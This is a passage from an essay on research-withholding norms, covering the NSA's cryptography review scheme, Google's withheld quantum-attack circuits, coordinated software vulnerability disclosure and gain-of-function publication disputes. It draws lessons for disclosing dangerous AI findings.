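Inman asked an internal NSA panel what to do, and it offered three options: do nothing, seek a new law, or persuade researchers to cooperate. He first tried for a law like the Atomic Energy Act, but neither Congress nor President Carter's administration wanted more military control over trade and universities. In a public speech to a communications and electronics association in March 1979, he warned that open publication was harming national security and that the NSA would seek legal powers unless somebody found another solution. The cryptographers therefore knew that they might be forced to restrict publication if they didn't do so voluntarily.

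At Inman's request, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies, as well as university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory review and rejected it. They had no security clearances, so they felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed, and they thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary arrangement. The group recommended a trial that would work as follows:

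1. The NSA consults the technical societies and announces which subjects it wants to see papers on.
2. It invites authors to send it their manuscripts when they submit them to a journal.
3. It returns each manuscript promptly and may propose changes, deletions or a delay, explaining its reasons as far as it can.
4. An author who disagrees can appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
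5. Authors and publishers remain free to ignore all of this.

Davida was the group's only dissenting member. He argued that it is hard to separate basic research from knowledge that people can apply directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would be the first step toward a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary.

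### How much the NSA changed

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme. It thought two affected national security, and Wallerstein reports that everyone was satisfied with how those cases ended. The whole field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 was a sizable number. But Pierce, writing in 1984, cites a history of the NSA according to which researchers had "all but officially ignored" the scheme. Both accounts could be true if most of the papers came from a few cooperative institutions. MIT, for instance, routinely sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

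In 1989 the NSA said it approved about 93% of the papers it received. The ACM report found that the scheme, which began as a two-year experiment, was still operating in 1994. A few authors had withheld papers at the NSA's request, others had made minor changes, and most researchers no longer felt threatened. The NSA had also helped Shamir and others get rid of a secrecy order on one of their patent applications. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) likewise found few requests for changes and no lasting harm to academic research.

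This record suggests that pre-publication review doesn't have to be a heavy burden, but it is much weaker evidence that the review protected anything important. The two most important discoveries, public-key cryptography and RSA, were already in print when the scheme began. NSA officials worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. They also disliked reviewing papers at the same time as the journals did, because by then other people had copies.

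The NSA had also tried to influence research earlier, through funding. It reviewed grant proposals for the National Science Foundation (NSF), including one for a grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA. According to the internal history, his wording was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat." In 1980 the NSF gave Adleman a grant on the condition that he let it check any results that might need classification, and that he wait up to 60 days before publishing them. MIT objected to this language and negotiated different terms for Rivest's grant. The university was already showing its papers to the NSA, so it evidently objected more to being required to submit them than to having them reviewed.

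Wallerstein also pointed out that cryptography was an unusually easy field to review. It had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and very few of their papers worried the government. The reviewing agency used cryptography every day and understood the papers. AI has far more researchers, and it would be hard to find a reviewer with a comparable advantage over the leading laboratories.

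### Why the NSA lost its hold

Researchers had good reason to suspect the NSA's motives. In the 1970s the agency advised on the Data Encryption Standard, a code designed by IBM that banks and other businesses used widely. In 1979 Inman called the accusation that the NSA had weakened the standard "totally false." Documents declassified decades later show that the agency had tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key left an attacker with 1/256 as many to try as a 64-bit key. According to the National Research Council, some of the NSA's other changes appear to have strengthened the code against an attack that few people knew about. But outsiders couldn't tell which changes weakened the code and which strengthened it, and the NSA benefited when foreigners used weak codes.

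The scheme also had no influence over researchers abroad. In 1991 the US government proposed a standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent an electronic message, using an algorithm that the NSA had designed. Officials then discovered that a German mathematician, Claus Schnorr, already held American and German patents on a similar algorithm. By 1991 American companies including Apple, IBM and Microsoft were also buying RSA's signature technology. Inman recalled that the review process lasted about a decade and "fell apart" because uses for cryptography had grown so rapidly, but the National Research Council said it was still in effect in 1996. Perhaps the NSA was still accepting papers long after most of the important work had moved beyond its influence.

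The most public act of defiance came in 1989 and involved Merkle, who by then worked at a Xerox research center. He had written a paper on ways to encrypt data quickly in ordinary software, at a time when most computers had no encryption hardware. Xerox circulated the paper to outside readers for several months and then decided not to let him publish it. Xerox executives said the NSA had reviewed the paper and preferred that it not appear (Markoff, 1989, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*). The NSA said it had no record of reviewing it.

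One of those readers gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco, who sent the paper to more than 8,000 sites on the computer network Usenet. In his post, *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (1989), Gilmore claimed that the NSA had threatened to stop buying from Xerox. A Xerox vice president denied that pressure from the agency had influenced the decision. Merkle had not asked Gilmore to publish the paper and said he disagreed with Gilmore's action.

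Gilmore had also found a gap in the export rules, which exempted published information. He first offered to mail a printed copy to anyone who sent him $10, and about twenty minutes later he posted the full text publicly. Neither the government nor Xerox took him to court. Gilmore had not written the paper and sold nothing to the NSA, so the scheme gave nobody any influence over him. The agency had been right to worry that papers would circulate during review.

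The arms regulations were the NSA's remaining means of control. In written answers published in *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992), the agency said it approved over 90% of the export licenses referred to it. Software companies had nonetheless complained to the White House that the process was slow and unpredictable. In 1996 most encryption software with keys longer than 40 bits was still on the Munitions List, along with weapons.

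Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, sued in 1995 after the State Department told him that he needed an arms-export license to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge ruled that computer source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. She then found the licensing system unconstitutional because it forced people to get official permission before speaking. A panel of appeals judges agreed in 1999, but the full court withdrew the panel's decision to rehear the case.

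That rehearing never took place, so the case left no binding appellate ruling. The government had moved most commercial encryption off the Munitions List at the end of 1996, and in January 2000 it allowed people to post encryption source code online if they notified officials. Companies had been pressing for looser rules throughout, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to Bernstein.

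Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that the damage was smaller than he had feared, because foreigners were slow to adopt the new codes. If he had to decide again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make good cryptography available to protect American companies. Hellman thought he had been right about cryptography, but he regretted that during the dispute he had listened to his ego and not tried hard enough to work out what was right.

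### Google withholds its circuits

In 2026 some cryptography researchers decided to withhold their own work. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects most cryptocurrency wallets and much of the internet's traffic. It depends on a calculation that is easy to do but, for ordinary computers, practically impossible to reverse. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could reverse it, but nobody had built one.

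On March 31, 2026, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) reported Google's estimate that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits, could break a cryptocurrency key in a few minutes. Earlier estimates had put the number of qubits about twenty times higher. Google published its estimates but withheld the circuits, which are the sequences of operations that the computer would carry out. Babbush and Neven said that Google had consulted the US government. Google was trying to start a norm, as OpenAI had with GPT-2, and Babbush and Neven urged other research teams to publish in the same way.

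*The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) describes how this came about. Gidney, a Google researcher, had found the improvement about a year earlier and expected to publish it, as he had published similar ones. This time, people he does not name objected that quantum computers might arrive within years, before some companies had replaced their vulnerable systems. Gidney thought this unlikely but put the chance above 10%. The two sides compromised by publishing a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing why. Gidney admits he was easy to persuade because he had always wanted to publish one.

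### A proof that hides its subject

An example shows how such a proof can work. A woman wants to convince her color-blind friend that two balls, which look identical to him, are different colors. He holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to her again. She tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same color, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. After twenty correct answers he can be confident that the colors differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which color.

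Google used a kind of zero-knowledge proof that doesn't require the prover and the checker to exchange messages back and forth. It published a program that simulates a circuit, checks the circuit's answers on 9,024 test inputs, and counts the qubits and operations the circuit uses. Google ran this program on the secret circuit, using software that produces a mathematical proof that a program has run correctly. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the circuit. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* compares this to proving that two secret numbers add up to 5 without revealing whether they are 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

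The program derived the test inputs from the circuit itself, so Google couldn't simply choose easy ones. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would have at most a 0.99^9024 chance, or about 2^−130, of passing all 9,024 tests. But Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* points out that Google had proved less than its headline suggested. The proof covered one step, adding two points on an elliptic curve, which the full attack would perform 28 times. It did not cover the rest of the attack or the assumptions about future hardware.

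Symbolic Software, a security firm, called the result a strong signal but not conclusive evidence. It still advised its clients to design new systems that quantum computers couldn't break, so Google's method had succeeded in warning at least one group of defenders. The firm worried mainly about the precedent. Google's team was credible, but if accepting such proofs became the norm, less credible people could use them too.

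In April, researchers at the security company Trail of Bits produced their own proof, which appeared to beat Google's on every measure. They did this by exploiting two flaws in Google's checking program, not by improving the circuit. By labeling operations with invalid codes, they could make the program carry out the most resource-intensive kind of operation without counting it. The program also failed to check that an operation's inputs and output were different qubits, which let them erase information in ways that a quantum computer can't.

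| | Google's circuit with fewest operations | Google's circuit with fewest qubits | Forged circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17 million | 17 million | 8.3 million |
| Most expensive operations | 2.1 million | 2.7 million | 0 |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |

Google fixed the flaw, which did not affect its scientific claims. Trail of Bits could find the flaw only because Google had published the checking program and clear instructions for using it. In the firm's view, a zero-knowledge proof doesn't remove the need for trust, because people who would otherwise have trusted quantum scientists have to trust programmers and cryptographers instead.

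### Two months of secrecy

At the beginning of June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published circuits similar to the ones Google had kept secret, along with his code. Ivezic (2026), in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, counts 63 days between Google's publication and Schrottenloher's. His circuits needed slightly more qubits than Google's but about a tenth fewer of the most resource-intensive operations.

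Gidney was not surprised. The most computationally demanding part of the attack is a multiplication, and in October 2025 his team had published a more efficient way to multiply in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Anyone who read both papers could combine them, and Schrottenloher did. "To keep one secret, you have to keep another," Gidney wrote. Google would have had to withhold the earlier paper too, and perhaps other work on multiplication, although most of it had nothing to do with breaking codes.

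He also gives three reasons to expect such proofs to fail even when no earlier paper gives the answer away:

- Announcing a secret attracts people to it. Quantum computing is a small field, and Gidney thinks wide publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem a hundredfold. Google's paper had already led others to start a public competition to improve the circuits.
- Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. The mathematician George Dantzig once solved two open problems in statistics because he had mistaken them for homework.
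- The proof identifies who has the secret. If powerful quantum computers already existed, criminals or governments would know whom to threaten.

Gidney concluded that "we should just publish openly." He was writing on his own blog, not announcing a change in Google's policy, but it is a bad sign for a proposed norm when the person whose work inspired it gives it up after two months. Two months is only one observation, and we can't tell from it how long a better-hidden secret would last. If it were the average delay in the earlier rediscovery calculation, outsiders would be finding such results at a combined rate of six a year.

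The delay probably did little good or harm. Nobody had a quantum computer that could run the circuits, and replacing the world's cryptography takes years. Defenders needed to know what resources an attack would require, and Google had told them that on the first day.

| | The NSA's review scheme | Google's proof |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the work withheld | An intelligence agency that had threatened to seek legal powers | People whom Gidney does not name; Google also consulted the US government |
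| What researchers withheld | A few whole papers and parts of others | The circuits, but not their cost |
| Could outsiders verify the finding? | Not if the paper stayed unpublished | Yes, for the main step of the attack |
| Could outsiders verify the danger? | No, because the NSA's reasons were often classified | Only partly, because they couldn't see how much the circuits would help an attacker |
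| How long the secret lasted | Unknown for most papers; Merkle's was out within months | About two months |

Google's arrangement was better than the Study Group's in one important respect, because it let outsiders confirm that there was something to withhold. The Study Group had to accept the need for secrecy as a working hypothesis. But even a perfect proof can't show that withholding is justified. Trail of Bits could not judge whether Google was right to hide its circuits, because that depended on details it hadn't seen.

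### Which AI findings could researchers prove this way?

Google could use a zero-knowledge proof because ordinary computers can test the kind of circuit it was withholding. An AI laboratory could do the same only if a public program could check its finding without human judgment.

An attack on software is the closest match to the cryptography case. The water-pump team could publish a simulator of the pump controller and prove that it has a series of commands that opens a valve in the simulation, without revealing the commands. But the simulator would have to contain the flaw, so attackers who downloaded it would know which software to search. And if the team forgot to rule out an impossible command, it could make the same kind of mistake as Google and prove that it has an attack that wouldn't work on a real pump.

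A laboratory could also try to prove a model's test score by publishing a digital fingerprint of the weights, then proving that the model with that fingerprint had answered 80% of a set of questions correctly. This would take a lot of computation for a large model, because the proof has to cover every step of the calculation and such models perform billions of operations for each word. The score could mislead people if the laboratory had trained the model on the answers. Choosing questions at random after the laboratory had fixed the weights would make it harder to train on them.

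Training methods would be even harder. To prove that a recipe produces a dangerous model, a laboratory would have to prove that it had carried out the entire training run as described. Some findings cannot be proved this way at all. For example, no program can check whether a chatbot changed the minds of real voters, or whether a pathogen designed by an AI would spread. Someone would have to do an experiment, and others would have to trust the report.

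Even where a proof is possible, publishing it would let everyone know that the capability exists. If only the pump manufacturers need convincing, the water-pump team could show them the attack privately and let them test it on their own controllers.

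## Delay with a deadline: how software flaws are disclosed

People who find a flaw in software usually report it first to the vendor, the company or volunteers who maintain the software. They publish the details after a set time, by which point the vendor should have released a patch. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, is a norm of withholding information that spread in peacetime among researchers who mostly wanted to publish.

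### A compromise between two camps

During the 1990s many researchers posted flaws as soon as they found them, often on a mailing list called Bugtraq. Supporters of this "full disclosure" said that vendors ignored private reports and that users deserved to know about the danger. Vendors wanted researchers to tell only them, because details published before a patch would also reach attackers.

In June 2000 a researcher who used the name rain forest puppy used Bugtraq to propose rules for disclosing software flaws. Vendors had been complaining that "we were never given a chance," or appealing to an unwritten standard of advance notice, so he wrote a standard down. He said in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (2000) that he would follow the policy himself and that others could copy or change it. He received more than 400 suggestions and published a second version that October.

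Rain forest puppy's *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (2000) gave a vendor five working days to answer the first email and required an update at least every five working days after that. A vendor could take as long as it reasonably needed if it stayed in touch, but the researcher could publish if it went silent. Researchers had to help vendors reproduce the problem, and the policy encouraged vendors to credit them in return, which rain forest puppy compared to citing sources in academic work.

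The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which had coordinated reports between researchers and vendors since 1988, moved toward the same compromise from the other side. *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000), posted to Bugtraq, announced that the center would publish flaws 45 days after receiving them, whether or not a patch existed. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still has this deadline and explains that without responsible disclosure, people who find flaws often feel they have to publish them to force vendors to act.

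Alan Paller, a security expert quoted by Government Technology, objected to the new rule, saying that "the bad guys don't need 45 days." Another commentator, Levy, attributed the change to younger programmers at CERT/CC who had grown up with full disclosure. If he was right, the norm spread partly through hiring, much as Finnemore and Sikkink would expect.

Rain forest puppy had proposed RFPolicy as a rule for himself. Within months, by November 2000, people on Bugtraq were using it to criticize a fellow researcher who had given Microsoft four days to fix a flaw. Rain forest puppy protested that his policy was "only one suggested way" of dealing with vendors, and hoped that he would be the only person ostracized for breaking it.

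People also disagreed about who should learn of a flaw early. *Security Flaw Finder Severs Ties with CERT* reports that a research firm, NGSS, stopped cooperating with CERT/CC when it learned that an industry group sponsoring the center charged its members for access to unpublished reports. International standards later set out how vendors should handle flaws. ISO/IEC 30111, from 2013, covers investigating and fixing them, and ISO/IEC 29147, from 2014, covers receiving reports and publishing advisories.

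In 2014, Google started Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software. For more than a decade before that, Google's researchers had let vendors choose when the details of a flaw were published. According to Project Zero (2019), many fixes took over six months and some never came. The new team gave every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before the details became public.

### One disclosure, day by day

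Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the water-pump controllers and follows Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* as it stood in November 2026. The disclosure might go like this:

- **Day 0:** The researcher sends the vendor a technical description and says that the details will become public on day 90.
- **Day 3:** The vendor acknowledges the report and asks for help reproducing the flaw. The researcher helps and suggests a patch.
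- **Day 7:** The researcher announces the vendor, the product and the date of the report, but nothing about the flaw itself.
- **Day 47:** The vendor releases a patch and credits the researcher in its notice to customers.
- **Day 90:** The researcher publishes the full details.

The researcher keeps the flaw secret for three months, then gets the credit and can publish in full. The vendor gets a free report and time to fix the flaw, and customers can install the patch before most attackers know what it fixes. Willis (2025) introduced the early announcement as a trial because many companies build other companies' software into their products and need to know that a fix is coming so they can pass it on.

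If the vendor stalls, the researcher publishes on day 90 anyway, without needing the vendor's agreement or a court order. The vendor then has to explain to its customers why it left them exposed. The deadline falls to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw, and if someone else publishes the details, Project Zero can do so immediately. Before November 2026, it also published at once when a vendor refused to fix a flaw, reasoning that there was no reason to keep something secret if the vendor didn't consider it a security problem.

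Project Zero has granted only five exceptions in twelve years, and it lists them publicly. The longest lasted 216 days and concerned Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors. Project Zero also applies the deadline to its own employer, Google. On November 3, 2026, its *Reporting Transparency* page listed six unfixed flaws that had passed their deadlines, five of them in Google's Android or Pixel products.

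### Whether deadlines speed up patches

By July 2025, Project Zero had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws, and vendors had fixed 95.5% of them in time, counting a short grace period. One vendor's response time had improved by 40% over seven years, and another had doubled the frequency of its security updates. But there was no comparison group, and vendors may have been improving anyway. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that had no deadline, so some of the improvement may have come from handling other people's reports more slowly.

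Researchers have tried to separate the effect of publicity from other causes. In *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004) studied how disclosure affected both attackers and vendors. In a later paper, Arora and three colleagues estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

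Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyzed the group's data on flaws from 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, vendors took longer to patch public flaws, possibly because people reported the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fixed those first. After adjusting for severity, the blog concluded that patches took 35% longer when only the vendor knew about the flaw, or 63% longer in a revised model.

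That conclusion is doubtful. In the kind of model the blog used, a positive coefficient normally means that patches arrive sooner. Read this way, the blog's first set of results implies that vendors patched privately reported flaws of average severity sooner in 2001 and 2002, and later only in 2003. The model also explained little of the variation. All these estimates measure the effect of publishing a flaw, whereas a deadline works mostly through the threat of publication.

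Publishing an unpatched flaw could also help attackers. Project Zero used to argue that this effect was small, because it published few unpatched flaws and turning a report into a working attack took a lot of skill. Anyone with that skill could usually find another flaw. This argument is weaker now that AI can do much of this work.

### Who learns more from a publication

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask when publishing research reduces misuse. They compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

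Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have discovered the same thing themselves, or if they can't understand or apply it. Those who gain most are therefore skilled enough to use the result but not to find it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone." The zone differs for the paper, the code and the weights.

Defenders also gain only if the knowledge is new to them and they can use it. An effective defense has to be possible, somebody has to work on it, and it has to reach the people who need it at a reasonable cost. The table applies some of these conditions to a flaw in the pump controllers, a method for imitating voices, and the weights of a model that can find flaws like the one in the controllers.

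| | Flaw in a pump controller | Method for imitating voices | Weights of the flaw-finding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, because flaws are fairly easy to find | Some governments would, but many criminals wouldn't | Only if they could train or steal a similar model |
| Is there a good defense? | Yes, a patch | Only partly, because detectors make mistakes | Only fixing every flaw the model can find |
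| How easily does the defense spread? | Through software updates, though slowly in industrial equipment | Slowly, because people have to stop trusting familiar voices | Slowly, through many separate vendors |

Shevlane and Dafoe discuss a real case in which criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The "vulnerability" was that people recognize one another by voice, which is useful and hard to give up. A system that detected fake voices might have to monitor everyone's calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector. When the developers of GROVER, a news-writing model, removed the articles that their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

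Many AI researchers had borrowed their arguments for openness from software security. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students who replicated GPT-2, told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often delay publication for only about a month, and he criticized OpenAI for taking much longer. But in software, that month gives the vendor time to write a patch, and as the EFF had objected, nobody could write one for GPT-2. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing would increase misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They leave out the other benefits of openness, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether researchers should publish.

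They also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same result, and say researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice for designing a norm, but a single laboratory that follows it still faces the last-holdout problem.

### Flaws by the thousand

When Shevlane and Dafoe wrote, AI could not yet find serious software flaws in large numbers. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many as the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) reports that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year.

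Finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws its models find in open-source software, including those found by Claude Mythos Preview, whose release it restricted. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the figures for May, which Anthropic has since updated.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
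| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, the share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number still unpatched tripled. Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers patched about three. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The backlog is probably somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, since some maintainers fix flaws without telling anyone and some of the reports may be false alarms. But outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had flagged, and they confirmed 94% of those they checked.

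Many of the maintainers are volunteers, and some have asked Anthropic to slow down. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a person reviews most reports, the company includes a suggested patch where possible, and it agrees on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports. OpenAI published its own plan in October 2026. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*, reports that the plan lets maintainers decide who learns about a flaw first.

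Flaws are staying secret for less time, even though maintainers need longer to fix them. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different people are increasingly finding the same flaws, because if one model can find a flaw, another probably can too. VulnCheck, a security company, notes that another firm found and fixed a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it.

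The earlier rediscovery formula shows why this matters for deadlines. If outsiders find a particular flaw at a combined rate of once per year, it has a 78% chance of staying secret for 90 days. If AI raises the rate to six times per year, that chance falls to 23%, but the flaw still has a 61% chance of staying secret for 30 days. These rates are invented, but they show how a deadline that was reasonable in 2014 could become too long even if nobody's views on disclosure changed.

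Both organizations shortened their deadlines in November 2026. Project Zero will move from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. From January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, down from 90, with extensions for some software that is hard to fix. Vendors had warned Project Zero that a sudden change would expose users while companies were still improving their procedures. Some vendors might also fix the flaws it reports before more serious ones, or decide they couldn't meet the deadline and stop trying.

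The two organizations disagree about whether to delay publication after a patch. Anthropic will wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install the patch. Project Zero has dropped its own 30-day wait because attackers can now use AI to work out a flaw from the patch almost immediately. Silvanovich argues that waiting gives users a false sense of secrecy. If she is right, even a vendor that releases a patch by the deadline may endanger customers who are slow to update.

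Anthropic had not always enforced its old deadline. In November it gave maintainers another 30 days to deal with serious flaws that it had reported more than 90 days earlier but not yet published. The extension was considerate to overworked volunteers, but a deadline puts pressure on vendors only if they expect researchers to keep to it.

Governments have also made rules for vendors. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers, from September 2026, to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. This duty leaves researchers free to decide when to publish.

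### Which parts AI could copy

Coordinated disclosure would work with few changes for some findings about AI. If a researcher discovers a prompt that defeats the safeguards of a model running on a company's own computers, the company can fix the problem for all its users at once. The researcher can give the company a deadline and publish after it passes. If the model is open-weight, its developer can release a safer version but can't make people stop using the old one.

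A laboratory that withholds a dangerous AI method could also claim credit for it the way security researchers do. Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding before it reveals the details, and its list had 7,349 entries in November 2026. The Partnership on AI suggested a similar approach for withheld papers. The laboratory could also follow Project Zero in announcing when it will publish and listing every exception, which would make it easier for others to tell whether it was following the norm.

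The threat to publish, which enforces the deadline, is harder to copy in AI. Publishing a software flaw embarrasses a vendor that could have fixed it, but publishing the weights of a dangerous model would harm the public, and no vendor could fix the problem. A laboratory could set a date for reconsidering whether to release the weights, but it might have to keep postponing the release. Its researchers would then have to wait indefinitely to publish, rather than the 90 days a security researcher waits.

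Coordinated disclosure has also benefited from the large number of software flaws. If seven out of ten researchers report privately and the other three publish everything, the seven still protect users from the flaws they found, unless the three find the same ones. A norm about software could therefore do some good from its first follower and grow gradually, even if some critical actors never agree to it. A norm against publishing one dangerous training method lacks this advantage. Software researchers may lose some of it too, as AI makes it more common for different people to find the same flaw.

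## Moratoria, journals and funders: the gain-of-function case

Biologists who discover how to make a virus more dangerous have no vendor to report it to, and a vaccine can take years to develop. Since 2001 they have relied on journals to screen papers and, for one year, on a voluntary halt to the riskiest experiments. The US government funds much of the work, and it has increasingly used its grants to forbid experiments that it once only asked researchers to think about.

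Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability or strengthens an existing one. Such changes also happen naturally, and the term covers a broad area of biology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). The controversy is about a small part of that area. *High Risk Research* (2026), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, uses "gain-of-function research of concern" for work on microorganisms that could increase the risk of illness or death in humans.

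Dual-use research of concern is research whose results someone could foreseeably misapply to threaten public health or national security. It overlaps with gain-of-function research, and making a flu virus spread more easily is probably both. Sequencing the gene for a natural toxin doesn't give anything a new function, but the sequence might still help a poisoner.

An altered virus can also escape from a laboratory that publishes nothing. Withholding the paper may prevent misuse but not accidents, while canceling the experiment prevents both. This helps explain why the debate moved from journals to funders.

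### What the journals did

In 2001 Australian scientists who were trying to make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice. According to GAO, the paper raised fears that terrorists could alter smallpox, a related human virus, in the same way. Later that year someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists. *Between Scylla and Charybdis* describes how governments then began to ask whether published biology could help terrorists.

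The editors of *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals responded with a joint statement in February 2003. They agreed that papers needed enough detail for others to reproduce the work, but that an editor should ask for changes to a paper or refuse it if the potential harm of publishing it outweighed the benefit to society. They did not agree on which papers this applied to. *Dual dual-use research of concern* sets out similar principles and notes that no national or international body had the legal authority to evaluate such research.

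The United States formed the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004, and three large British funders began checking grant applications for possible misuse in 2005. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* found little public information about how such reviews worked in practice.

Most journals did not write the duty into their rules. Around 2011 the bioethicist David Resnik and his colleagues surveyed 400 life-science journals, and 155 replied. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that 7.7% of those that replied, about twelve journals, had a written policy on dual-use papers. About nine had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use papers without having heard the term, and another seemed to think a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review. The journals that did not reply were probably no more interested in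 the subject than those that did.

Nobody knows how many papers editors have changed or refused for security reasons, because journals don't have to report these decisions. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* mentions several cases where an editor persuaded authors to remove or change details. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* finds that editors have almost always published gain-of-function papers in full, usually after asking for more information about safety precautions and often with an editorial defending the research. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists disputed papers on the 1918 flu virus, two kinds of bird flu and horsepox, all of which were published after special review.

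These examples may make editors look more permissive than they are, since a paper that an editor quietly refused would not have become famous. But a refusal doesn't bind other journals. The horsepox paper, which described how to build a relative of smallpox from mail-order DNA, appeared in *PLOS ONE* in 2018 after two other journals turned it down.

### Two papers on bird flu

The bird flu virus H5N1 has killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it doesn't pass easily from person to person. In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) were studying whether that could change. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands altered the virus and let it adapt in ferrets, whose airways resemble ours. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison combined a bird flu gene with a human flu virus. Both produced viruses that spread through the air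 between ferrets.

Fouchier announced his result at a conference that September. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that he called the experiment "stupid" and the result "very bad news," and described the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make." Newspapers widely repeated these remarks. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*, and the editors asked NSABB for advice.

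In December the board voted unanimously that the journals could describe the findings of both papers but should leave out what a reader would need to repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the board worried mainly about deliberate misuse and less about accidents in laboratories that copied the work. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was no precedent for withholding the results of a publicly funded project after its authors had submitted them.

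The board could only advise. The journals were willing to cooperate, but Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, wanted the government to produce a plan for giving the missing details to scientists who needed them.

On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would pause this kind of experiment for 60 days while governments and the public discussed it. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 people, most of them flu researchers and health officials, and they favored publishing both papers in full after a delay.

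NSABB met again in late March to consider revised versions of the two papers. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained afterward that the organizers had planned the meeting to produce this outcome. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, about six months after the board had advised against it.

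### Why redaction failed

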